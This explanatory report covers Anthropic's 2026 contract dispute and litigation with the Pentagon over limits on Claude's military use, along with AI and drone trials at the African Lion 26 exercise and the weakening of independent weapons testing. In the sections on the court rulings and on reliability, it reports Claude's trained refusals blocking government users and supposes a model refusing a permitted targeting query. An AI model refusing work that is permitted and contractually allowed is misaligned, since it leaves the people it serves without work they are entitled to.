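The fullest public account of the negotiations is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's policy for the military already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. In fall 2025 the department asked it to drop all remaining restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

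Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), giving a different reason for each limit. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", an objection that does not depend on how good the models are. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, and said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable.

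Hegseth replied on social media the next day that the department "must have full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

Yet the Pentagon also said it had no interest in either use that Anthropic had excluded: mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to its spokesman, Sean Parnell, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. If so, the limits would have ruled out little that the military wanted to do.

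The two sides may have meant different things by surveillance. Amodei's example was legal. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of each person's life. Parnell's assurance covered illegal surveillance, so it may not have covered this. Autonomous weapons are also lawful, since the Pentagon's directive allows them after a senior review. A contract for "all lawful uses" would therefore have permitted both, whatever the department intended at the time. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic said the Pentagon's last offer had "made virtually no progress" on preventing these uses.

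### Would the drill in Agadir have broken the limits?

Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". In Agadir a person approved the target and ordered the artillery to strike. By that definition, the guns would not be fully autonomous even if a model's answer to an officer's question had led the officer to the target.

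Anthropic also accepted some uses in real operations. One of its executives questioned Claude's role in a military operation while talking to a software vendor, and the Pentagon later cited this as a reason to distrust the company. But Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

The limit is harder to apply if an officer has only seconds to approve each target that Claude ranks, so that approval becomes a formality. Read literally, the limit doesn't apply, because nothing fires without the officer's click and the weapon still has a human in the loop. But Anthropic's reason for the limit does apply, because the model's mistakes would be acted on with almost no check. Stan reported that Shyam Sankar of Palantir denies that AI picks the targets. But at the planning speed he claims, a person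 would have time for little more than a click on each strike. To address this problem, a contract would have to specify what counts as approval, for example by setting a minimum time for reviewing the evidence.

If software instead sent Claude's top-ranked target straight to a launcher and nobody could intervene, the weapon would clearly be fully autonomous. A version that gave an officer 30 seconds to cancel would be a borderline case, because the software would select and engage the target but would not take people out of the loop "entirely". It is also unclear whether the limit would apply if another program picked the target and Claude only summarized the reports about it.

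Borderline cases like these support a senior official's complaint in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that there was considerable gray area around both limits and that the Pentagon couldn't negotiate each use with a supplier. The criticism of the wording is fair, although the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the Pentagon's own directive is no clearer.

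Anthropic would probably not have known about a violation, because it can't see the military's prompts to Claude. It also can't shut down a model after delivering it.

### The designation and the two lawsuits

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was treating Claude as a danger in one threat and as essential in the other.

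On the day of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Toropin (2026) called the designation unprecedented because it could force other contractors to stop using an American company's product.

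Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military computer systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, which comes from a 2018 law on federal supply chains, can apply more broadly, potentially to all federal contracts, as Lawfare explains.

The early rulings differed. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the section 3252 designation and Trump's and Hegseth's orders, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, left the section 4713 designation in force. The appeals court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military AI during a war, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. As a result, during African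 Lion contractors could not use Claude in new work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere. The Pentagon was still phasing it out of its own systems.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The government then told the appeals court that her decision concerned a separate action under a different law, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 25 September the appeals court upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. The table compares the two decisions.

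| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest conduct covered | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does it require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, the cause was a contract dispute |
| Did Anthropic need a hearing first? | Yes, notice and a chance to respond | No, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
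| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

The different wording of the laws explains much of this. Lin read section 3252 as a law against "covert acts or hacks", which didn't fit a company that had openly argued over contract terms. Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without meaning harm, and that Anthropic had done so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that he accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive. The two readings are therefore compatible.

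Their constitutional findings are much harder to reconcile. Lin relied on a Pentagon memo that complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also cited an email to Amodei from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Michael sent it the day after the formal designation, which made her doubt that the Pentagon really feared sabotage. Katsas drew the opposite conclusion. The Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of public advocacy on AI safety, so he thought the refusal to sign, rather than the advocacy, had caused the break.

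The judges also described Anthropic's power over Claude differently. Lin called the limits on military use purely contractual, because Anthropic can't enforce them technically. Katsas pointed to restrictions in the model itself that had stopped government users from completing tasks. One known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude in 2025. Neither ruling came with public figures on how often the military's separate version refused requests, which would be the best evidence of whether Katsas' worry was realistic.

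Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The National Law Review's analysis supports her concern with an example. Under the majority's reading, a software company's ordinary ability to cut off customers who don't pay could make it a supply-chain risk.

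On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance.

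Civilian agencies can still buy Claude. In late October the government's purchasing agency agreed on a 40% discount for them, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

### Should a supplier set such limits?

The main argument against suppliers' limits is that they weaken democratic control, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarizes its brief).

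Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. Such a call would be useless with a drone swarm 100 seconds away, which is a strong argument against giving a company a say in individual operations. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation.

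The argument is weaker against terms both sides agree on in advance. An elected government can accept such terms or buy elsewhere, and the Pentagon had worked under these two terms for about two years.

Reliability is a separate concern. Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage". For example, a model might refuse to list the vehicles near a bridge because the officer's question mentions killing the crews. The officer would lose time even though the contract clearly allowed the request. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and a model doesn't change by itself after delivery, so testers can find many of these refusals beforehand. But they can't try every question an officer might ask in battle.

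In Anthropic's favor, a developer knows a lot about how its model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". But the Pentagon knows more about war, and it can test models on secret data that the company never sees. Knowledge of failures is also a better reason for a warning than for a ban. For example, an aircraft maker states the maximum load, but an air force may still exceed it in an emergency. Knowledge of failures also does little to justify the surveillance limit, since a more reliable model would be better at surveillance.

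Anthropic's better argument is that a company may refuse to sell something for a purpose it considers wrong or unsafe. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help with the change. Refusing does put more pressure on the government when it has no other supplier. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael admitted relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

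When the military has several suppliers, one company's refusal threatens it much less but also protects the public less. If Anthropic refuses to let Claude run an autonomous weapon, the Pentagon can ask a competitor. Amodei said that leaving such decisions to a private company wasn't tenable in the long term and that Congress should set the limits, according to another Fortune (2026) article. A law would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, and voters could hold the legislators who passed it to account, so suppliers' limits make most sense as a stopgap until Congress acts.

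### Claude's replacement in Maven

The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by October 2026, though it is unclear exactly when it removed Claude from Maven. Michael told reporters on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", and that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had also moved. After the September ruling, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether (MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

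People familiar with the matter gave the BBC a later end date. According to TVN24, they said the Pentagon was still using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence in the week before it confirmed that it had stopped, weeks after Hegseth's deadline. They described Claude as part of Maven but did not make clear whether Maven still used it that week, so Michael could be right about Maven even if other offices took longer. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed how hard it is to remove such a model once it is part of a larger system.

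Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He was a leading figure in the dispute and gave no error rates, so his account is weak evidence of how well the new models work.

The new models probably came without Anthropic's two limits, because Hegseth's January order requires every AI contract to allow "any lawful use". OpenAI reportedly agreed with the Pentagon on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a message to his staff as "safety theater".

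## Whether the systems passed a test

Michael's evidence that newer models worked better than Claude in Maven was that users liked them. Similarly, much of the public evidence from African Lion 26 consists of soldiers, officers and makers saying that the equipment worked. Army writers also called some of the equipment "validated", which suggests that it had passed a test.

### Four kinds of evidence

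A Moroccan soldier and an American sergeant used the translation tool in front of the Army secretary, which showed that the software and the radios could work together at least once. Birk called the radio trial a "proof of concept", which is fair. The demonstration doesn't show how often the tool would work on an ordinary day.

The three-minute decision in Agadir was not part of an experiment, because no second staff handled the same target without Maven for comparison. AFRICOM did run an experiment in California during African Lion. Its Curtain Call system warns an operator of approaching drones, and the operator launches a "curtain" of small drones to stop them. The team compared an attack by one drone with a coordinated attack by several, and the system responded faster than in earlier tests, according to DVIDS's *AFRICOM advances drone swarm defense system in second field test* (2026).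 DroneXL (2026) noted that AFRICOM had released no confirmed count of interceptions. The system may therefore have become faster without stopping more drones.

In an operational test, typical users work with the equipment against realistic opposition, and the testers set the criteria beforehand so that they can't later define success as whatever the equipment did best. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, distinguishes operational testing from developmental testing, which checks whether a system meets its design requirements. A robot vehicle could meet a requirement to cross ten kilometers of sand and still be of little use to soldiers who need an hour to start it.

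Validation means that the evidence meets a stated standard for a particular use. Testers could validate the claim that an interceptor stops at least 80% of small drones in daylight over open desert, but not the claim that it is "ready", because it isn't clear what result would prove that wrong.

The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has published test results that include failures. Citing a DOT&E review, FlightGlobal reported that a Navy missile for attacking air defenses succeeded in only one of three tests in fiscal 2025. A new jamming pod did at least as well as its predecessor against the threats in the tests, but DOT&E judged it unsuitable for operational missions, mainly because it was unreliable. No comparable result is public for any system in Morocco.

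### Surveys, onboard data and observers

SETAF-AF chose companies to meet four needs, including deep attack and defense. These categories help the Army compare competing products only if the products do the same job under the same conditions. For example, a drifting balloon and a munition that flies 290 kilometers can both serve deep attack, but they are not comparable.

The main method, as Chase described it before the exercise, was to be a digital survey of soldiers about the equipment. Their answers would produce charts and a scorecard for each company. The companies and US Army Europe and Africa, SETAF-AF's parent command, would then use the results to guide development and purchases. Hepburn said G-TEAD planned to add data recorded by the machines and the judgment of expert observers for its own eight products.

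| Source | What it can measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers' surveys | Ease of use, workload, trust in the equipment | Errors that the soldiers didn't notice |
| Onboard data | Times, routes, lost links, how often an operator took over | Whether the "enemy" on the screen was really an enemy |
| Expert observers | What happened on the ground, and whether it fitted the plan | Rare failures and events out of sight |

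DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says surveys are "often the only means" of evaluating usability, workload, fatigue and frustration, and calls for them to be designed scientifically. Soldiers are the best judges of whether a laptop was readable in the desert sun, but they can't reliably report how many trucks the image recognition missed, because they may have missed them too. ULTRA's onboard computer could record how many times an operator took over the steering, a figure that Overland AI did not publish.

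An average score can also hide failures. Suppose ten soldiers rate two drones from one to five. Eight give the first drone a five, and two give it a one because it lost its radio link. Eight give the second drone a four, and two give it a five. Both average 4.2, but the first failed for two of the ten soldiers.

The soldiers in Morocco had little time to form an opinion. Roldan reported that the three days of Bumblebee training consisted of classes, practice and a final exercise, and a sergeant said his unit had never trained with such a system before. Three days is long enough to judge whether the controls are easy to learn, but not to learn how the drone holds up over months of use or whether soldiers would still check its suggestions after many good ones. Inexperience can also make equipment look worse than it is, since a beginner may crash a drone that works well.

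The makers' staff were also close by. Overland AI's team trained the soldiers and Marines on ULTRA, and the company's own account, carried by MilitaryLeak as *Overland AI Demos Combat Capabilities with Autonomous Ground Vehicles* (2026), includes only favorable feedback. CBS News saw contractors collecting feedback directly from soldiers while competing for contracts. People tend to be polite to someone who has just spent a day teaching them. Soldiers may also rate a vehicle as reliable if an engineer repairs a fault in five minutes, although no engineer would be there in battle. A good test could still include the makers' staff if someone recorded every time they helped. The Army Test and Evaluation Command, whose job is to do this kind of work, took part in the exercise but has published no findings from it.

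Makers could also change their products during the exercise. Lt. Col. Leonguerrero told Chase that the aim was to "test, fail, fix, and validate" technology, and Gen. Anderson called African Lion "a laboratory for innovation", according to DVIDS (2026). This is a good way to improve equipment, but it makes the results harder to interpret. If a vehicle got stuck on three of its first five runs, then completed the next five after a software update, its total of seven successes in ten runs would not reflect how either version performed. The Army would have to start a new count for the updated version after the last change.

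### What G-TEAD planned and what it reported

On 20 April G-TEAD announced that soldiers in Morocco would evaluate all eight of its capabilities, which came from five companies. The total is eight only if Mach Industries' balloons, the balloons' Gremzi camera and the Stratos Dark Wing are counted separately. On 23 June G-TEAD reported that it had validated two deep-attack capabilities.

| | April plan | June report |
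|---|---|---|
| Number | Eight capabilities to evaluate | Two capabilities "validated" |
| Direct work by G-TEAD | No distinction between the eight | Products of Mach Industries and Kraken Kinetics |
| Evidence | Soldiers, onboard data, expert observers | "Critical performance data", without figures |
| Criteria for success | None published | None published |
| Failures | Not applicable | None mentioned |

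The two capabilities are probably Mach's balloons with their equipment and Kraken's Terminus module, though Hepburn doesn't say so directly. G-TEAD described its role with the other six products, including the Long Range Precision Munition and the Ghost X drone, as coordination. Those six didn't necessarily fail, since other Army offices handled some of the work and the program's own staff launched the munition.

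The meaning of "validated" here is unclear. Hepburn also wrote that the Army secretary "validated" G-TEAD's way of working, which can only mean that he approved of it. Elsewhere in the same article, Hepburn wrote that the exercise supplied the data "required to validate their readiness", which suggests that the validation may still have been to come. Most likely, "validated" means that the products worked well enough for the Army to stay interested.

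By early December the Army had not published the criteria, failure rates or scorecards. It may have good reasons to keep some of this secret, because an enemy would want to know when a weapon fails and companies don't want rivals to read their scorecards. But it could safely publish the number of attempts, and the Pentagon has sometimes published failures too, as DOT&E's missile results show.

General statements by the Army's press staff are no substitute for test results. *US forces test scalable warfighting technologies with partners during African Lion 26* (Spence, 2026), the caption to a video of drone training, says that the experimentation "accelerated target detection" and "shortened decision timelines". The Army posted it on 28 April, four days before the main scenarios began. The wording probably came from a standard description of the exercise, so similar sentences in later Army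 articles are weak evidence that anyone measured an improvement.

G-TEAD's next trial looked more like an operational test. From 9 to 14 May it helped run a contest in Poland for sensors that help medics decide which casualties to treat first. *Accelerating Lifesaving Tech Through the Army's Innovation Engine* (Hepburn, 2026) describes how Army units designed a complete mass-casualty scenario for six companies chosen from 198 entries. The companies trained the soldiers, medics applied the sensors, and Army evaluators assessed whether the devices could identify internal bleeding and other dangerous conditions. Each device had a definite task it could fail at. But if healthy soldiers played the casualties, the devices had no real bleeding to detect.

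### What eleven successes in a row would show

Even a perfect record says less than it seems to when the number of attempts is small. Suppose a team makes eleven independent attempts with a drone and succeeds every time. If the drone's true success rate is p, the chance of eleven successes in a row is p multiplied by itself eleven times, or p¹¹. Statisticians often set the lower limit for p where that chance is 5%:

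p¹¹ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 0.76

The result, 76%, is called the one-sided 95% lower bound. A drone that fails almost one time in four would still succeed in all eleven attempts in about 5% of series, and one that fails one time in ten would do so in 31%. The next table shows how slowly the bound rises.

| Successes in a row, with no failures | Lower bound for the true success rate |
|---|---|
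| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 11 | 76% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The Army launched five Long Range Precision Munitions in Morocco. Even if all five worked exactly as intended, the true success rate could be as low as 55%. That rate might be acceptable for a cheap weapon, but a commander would need to know it to decide how many to fire at one target.

The Bayonet Innovation Team hit eleven targets with its drones in one day, but the 76% lower bound doesn't apply to that result because the number of drones launched isn't public. If the team launched 15 drones, its success rate was 73% and the lower bound is about 49%. The calculation also assumes that the attempts were independent. If one pilot made all eleven attacks on parked targets during the same clear morning, the results would reveal little about how often the drones would hit moving trucks in a sandstorm.

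Rare but serious errors are much harder to rule out. To show with the same confidence that software mistakes a civilian for a fighter less than once in 1,000 cases, testers would need to run it on about 3,000 scenes with civilians and find no such mistakes. No exercise could stage that many, so testers would also have to use recorded pictures and simulations. DOT&E accepts that live tests can't cover every combat situation, but wants testers to keep checking simulations against physical tests.

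### What a stronger test would report

The Pentagon's rules for testing AI, set out in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), require testers to keep a separate set of test data that the developers never see. The set must include both familiar and unfamiliar examples and allow for faulty inputs. These rules would not have allowed a test like the one in Colorado, where staff trained the recognition software on the same wrecks it later had to find.

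The manual also calls for two figures that a simple hit count leaves out, precision (the share of the software's flags that are right) and recall (the share of real targets it finds). The invented detector that found 90 of 100 targets but raised 198 false alarms had a precision of 31% and a recall of 90%. Other parts of the manual cover deliberate attempts to fool the software, how much work the system can handle, and how well users can notice and react when it does something unexpected.

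For the operations center in Agadir, a stronger test could use 60 prepared scenes and two staffs of similar experience. Each staff would handle half of the scenes with Maven and half without it, so that a difference in skill between the two wouldn't decide the result. Thirty scenes would contain real targets. Fifteen would contain decoys, such as inflatable launchers, and 15 would contain civilian sites, some with an outdated database entry that lists them as military. During part of the test, the opposing force would jam the links to the drones. The results might look like this, with invented numbers that treat the two staffs as one:

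| | With Maven | Without Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time per decision | 3 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Real targets approved | 28 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Decoys approved | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Civilian sites approved | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Precision | 78% | 85% |
| Recall | 93% | 73% |

A fair comparison would require showing each scene once with Maven and once without, to different staffs. In these results, the staff works much faster and finds more real targets with Maven, but it also approves more decoys. If the Army published only the first row, it could accurately report a great success while leaving out the decoy errors. The difference for civilian sites, two against one, could easily be due to chance, so the testers would need many more such scenes before drawing a conclusion.

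Testers would also have to separate results with jamming from results without it. If the staff took three minutes with good links and an hour with bad ones, the average would match neither situation. A useful report on ULTRA would likewise separate the two conditions, and would give the distance driven, the number of times a person took over, and what the vehicle did after losing contact.

A good score for one part of a system doesn't guarantee that the whole system will perform well. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warned that technical measures may not correspond directly to performance in operations. For example, a new version of the image-recognition software might find more trucks but also raise so many flags that staff stop checking them properly.

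### The Army's case for quick trials

Field trials have advantages over slow, formal tests. A two-year test of a small drone, however accurate, could produce results for a model that nobody wants anymore. Chase pointed out that if equipment fails in Morocco's heat and dust, its maker knows immediately. Correcting a fault in a prototype is also cheaper than correcting it in a thousand finished vehicles. 1st Lt. Burdette told Kamara that his soldiers were learning to use autonomous systems in real-world scenarios, "not just theory".

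A December 2025 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, supports part of this case. GAO said that problems discovered during testing had contributed to delays in weapons programs, and that testing could become less reactive with fuller use of leading practices, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly as a product develops. An exercise that brings soldiers, engineers and professional testers together in the desert is a good setting for these practices.

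G-TEAD has since described a more structured process, which Harper (2026) reports in *Army playing ‘ACEs’ to meet commanders’ capability needs*. A commander first describes a problem, and 150 to 250 companies usually respond. Fifteen show their products in a soldier-led demonstration, and five of them receive contracts. These five get feedback from the soldiers and the Army Test and Evaluation Command, and have 45 days to improve their products before an operational assessment. The commander makes the final choice.

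This process lets the Army compare rival products directly, and the second event shows whether the makers fixed what the soldiers disliked. But Col. Christopher Hill, who heads G-TEAD, said a company whose system looks the same after 45 days has proved it is "not an agile company". An interceptor that worked well from the start could therefore lose points for not changing. Hill didn't mention a minimum score. If all five products are poor, a commander under pressure might choose the least bad one.

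The amount of testing the Army needs depends on how it will use the results. A week with soldiers is a reasonable basis for choosing which of 15 drones to try next, or for buying a few translation radios while an interpreter stays nearby, but a poor one for trusting software to rank targets in a town. The unnamed officer who spoke to CBS News about responsibility took a similar view, calling AI a "force multiplier that we have to continue to test on".

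### Independent testing in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon has cut back the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which is supposed to provide the more demanding kind of test. Congress created the office in 1983 after several scandals, including M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. Its director reports to the defense secretary and to Congress, so the officials who buy a weapon can't overrule the office's findings.

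On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered a reorganization that cut DOT&E from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30, though the number later rose to 45. The land warfare section, the one closest to the Army's work in Morocco, went from 19 posts to four and had five in January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office also lost a directorate whose work included emerging technologies. Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year. He later described his wider approach to buying weapons as accepting more "acquisition risk" to reduce "operational risk", meaning that a late weapon can be more dangerous to soldiers than an imperfect one.

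DOT&E oversaw 265 programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later. Some programs left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs to cover, some in fields they didn't know well, and that this raised the risk of weapons with undocumented faults reaching troops. GAO did not identify a case of this happening.

DOT&E's oversight is most limited for fast-track projects. In February 2026, it oversaw only 15 of about 110 programs on the Pentagon's main fast-track route, and its staff worried that the services could use such routes to avoid tests required by law. Most of the equipment in Morocco was at an even earlier stage and probably wasn't on DOT&E's oversight list. The department-wide and Army sections of DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report have no chapter on Maven or ULTRA.

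The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 also lists testing and certification among possible "blockers" and sets up a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth said that barriers in testing now count as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", as quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The team that removes these barriers is part of Michael's office. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Michael would also oversee the Pentagon's AI office and its Test Resource Management Center. Michael, who is in charge of speeding up AI, therefore also has authority over part of the testing system, though not over DOT&E.

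Testing guidance covers language models the least. The strategy calls for the newest models to be in use within 30 days of public release, but the 2024 testing manual doesn't apply to generative AI, the category that includes Claude and its replacements. The manual is due to be updated once test methods mature. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives developers and testers advice for the earlier stages, and in September 2025 the Department of Defense (2025) completed another guidebook, for autonomous systems. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, by the department's testing specialists, still describes the methods and tools for AI as "emerging".

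The public can also see less of the testing that does take place. By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's website, according to a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The lawmakers who signed the letter asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the staff cuts. Maven was due to become a program of record by the end of September, so the next annual report could be the first with a chapter on it, if DOT&E puts Maven on its list and the Pentagon publishes the report.

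## Purchases and a permanent test site in Morocco

G-TEAD wanted to get equipment to soldiers much faster than formal testing usually allows. When African Lion 26 began, Hepburn wrote that the office's teams look for affordable products that soldiers have tried and that can reach the field within 90 days of an exercise. The exercise ended on 8 May, so the 90 days ran out on 6 August. As far as published accounts show, the Army has not bought anything as a result of the tests in Morocco.

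Hepburn described what the teams were looking for but did not commit the Army to buying it. In June, Hepburn wrote that data from the exercise would feed into recommendations on what to buy, but named no contract. The Army could have ordered a few units through a small agreement that it never announced.

Some of the makers found buyers, but the sales have only a weak connection to the exercise in Morocco. The Army ordered Smart Shooter's sights and the second Bumblebee before the exercise. The Marine Corps ordered self-driving vehicles in June, soon after Marine engineers worked with ULTRA at Cap Draa, so the exercise may have influenced that order. But the Marines plan to use the vehicles first for resupply, a job that nobody reported ULTRA doing in Morocco.

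In September the Army awarded ten contracts for counter-drone equipment, worth a combined $4.2 billion according to ExecutiveGov. That total is the most the Army may order. *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that the Army had committed only $50 million so far, or about 1%, and that the rest depended on Congress. Nobody has tied these awards to the tests in Morocco.

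### From a trial to a contract

Col. Hill of G-TEAD said that Army field commands had always had equipment gaps but never the authority to buy equipment or the money to develop it, according to El Español's *EEUU y Marruecos probarán nuevos sistemas antidrones en un campo de experimentación* (2026). To address this, Hill's office now runs "accelerated capability events" for individual commands, which are competitions with soldier-led demonstrations.

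*Bridging the Modernization Gap* (Hepburn, 2026) describes how a product can get from such an event to a purchase. Companies first compete for cash prizes, which help cover the cost of taking part. The best then bring their products to soldiers for a two-week demonstration. Products that pass stay with a unit for a longer "leave-behind" period, during which soldiers use them in their daily work. A successful company can then win an Other Transaction Agreement, a contract that avoids many of the normal purchasing rules and can pay for a prototype. A regular program office still has to decide whether to buy the product in large numbers.

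The leave-behind period could show how equipment holds up in long use, which African Lion 26 was too short to do.

G-TEAD can move quickly when the need is urgent and a working product exists. After drones entered Polish and Romanian airspace in late 2025, G-TEAD sent a team within days to bring in a counter-drone system proven in combat, according to the U.S. Army. Many of the products in Morocco were less mature, and the Army had no emergency that required it to choose one.

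### The counter-drone event in 2027

SETAF-AF will hold its first accelerated capability event at Tan-Tan in spring 2027. Its commander, Maj. Gen. Matthew Brown, has said his top priority for new technology is to protect command posts and expeditionary troops from drones flown by terrorist groups, according to Defense Daily's *Counter-UAS Top Innovation Priority For Commander Of Army Forces In Africa*. G-TEAD will evaluate up to 15 systems in five categories, which ExecutiveGov lists:

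- a complete kit that troops can fly to a new position
- detection of small drones
- kinetic defeat, which means physically destroying a drone
- nonkinetic defeat, for example by jamming
- passive protection, which limits the damage if a drone gets through

The detection requirements are more specific than anything G-TEAD published for the 2026 tests. According to The Vanguard USA's *Army to test up to 15 counter-drone systems in Morocco*, the Army wants equipment that can detect and identify a small, radio-silent drone from nearly a mile away, by day or night. It also wants to track large drones from five miles and smaller ones from almost two.

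Many detectors pick up the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so they would miss a drone that doesn't use one, like those Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia. A drone flying at 20 meters a second covers a mile in about 80 seconds, so a command post would have little more than a minute to identify it and shoot it down.

The reported requirements don't include a limit on false alarms. These would probably be more common near a town than in the open desert at Tan-Tan, as with Maven's image recognition.

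Soldiers will run the demonstrations in February and March. An operational assessment will follow in April and May, alongside African Lion 2027. Officials said the Army would review the results before deciding what to buy, and that it aims to get approved equipment to soldiers within 180 days of the evaluation. If the evaluation ends with the exercise on 7 May, the 180 days would end on 3 November 2027.

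In May 2026 Hepburn had given the same 180 days as the length of a whole event. An event of that length starting on 1 February would end on 31 July, three months earlier. The Army may award up to five contracts, according to Africtelegraph's *Le Maroc accueillera 15 essais anti-drones de l'US Army en 2027*. This event will be easier to judge than the last one if the Army publishes which companies won, how their products performed and when soldiers received them.

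### AMTEC

On 13 July 2026, AFRICOM and the Royal Moroccan Armed Forces signed a memorandum of understanding to create the Africa Multidomain Training and Experimentation Center (AMTEC) at Tan-Tan. According to ADF Magazine, it should open by 2030 and will have three parts. Troops will use a large training area to practice with weapons, radios and jammers. A drone academy will teach operators, instructors and planners from Morocco and other African countries, with a focus on terrorist threats in West Africa. An innovation center will develop and test cheap equipment, with academics in its design teams.

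Companies are already using the training area. In July an Army official would not say whether this was the overseas range that Army Secretary Driscoll had promised industry in June, according to DefenseScoop's *Africom, Morocco to establish new tech-focused training and experimentation center*. On 7 August the Army included the area among five ranges that private companies can apply to use, even without a government contract.

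Covenant Industries, the first company to use the new program, had tested its Anthem cruise missile in Morocco the day before. It fired the missile 14 days after the Army invited it, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *L’armée américaine accélère ses essais de missiles grâce à un nouveau dispositif* (2026). In Los Angeles Times' *Army moves to speed weapons development, battlefield deployment* (2026), an Associated Press report, Driscoll said companies could wait 12 to 18 months for a range and promised access within 30 days. The Army can't guarantee a particular place or time, according to Military Times' *Army opens test ranges to private industry* (2026).

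By November the wait had fallen to 33 days and the program had six ranges, La Nouvelle Tribune reported. Companies had made 156 requests across the six ranges. The Army had completed 15 tests, had 14 more ready and was preparing another 93, which leaves 34 requests unaccounted for. If the 33 days are an average for only the companies that have already reached a range, the average could be longer once those still waiting are included.

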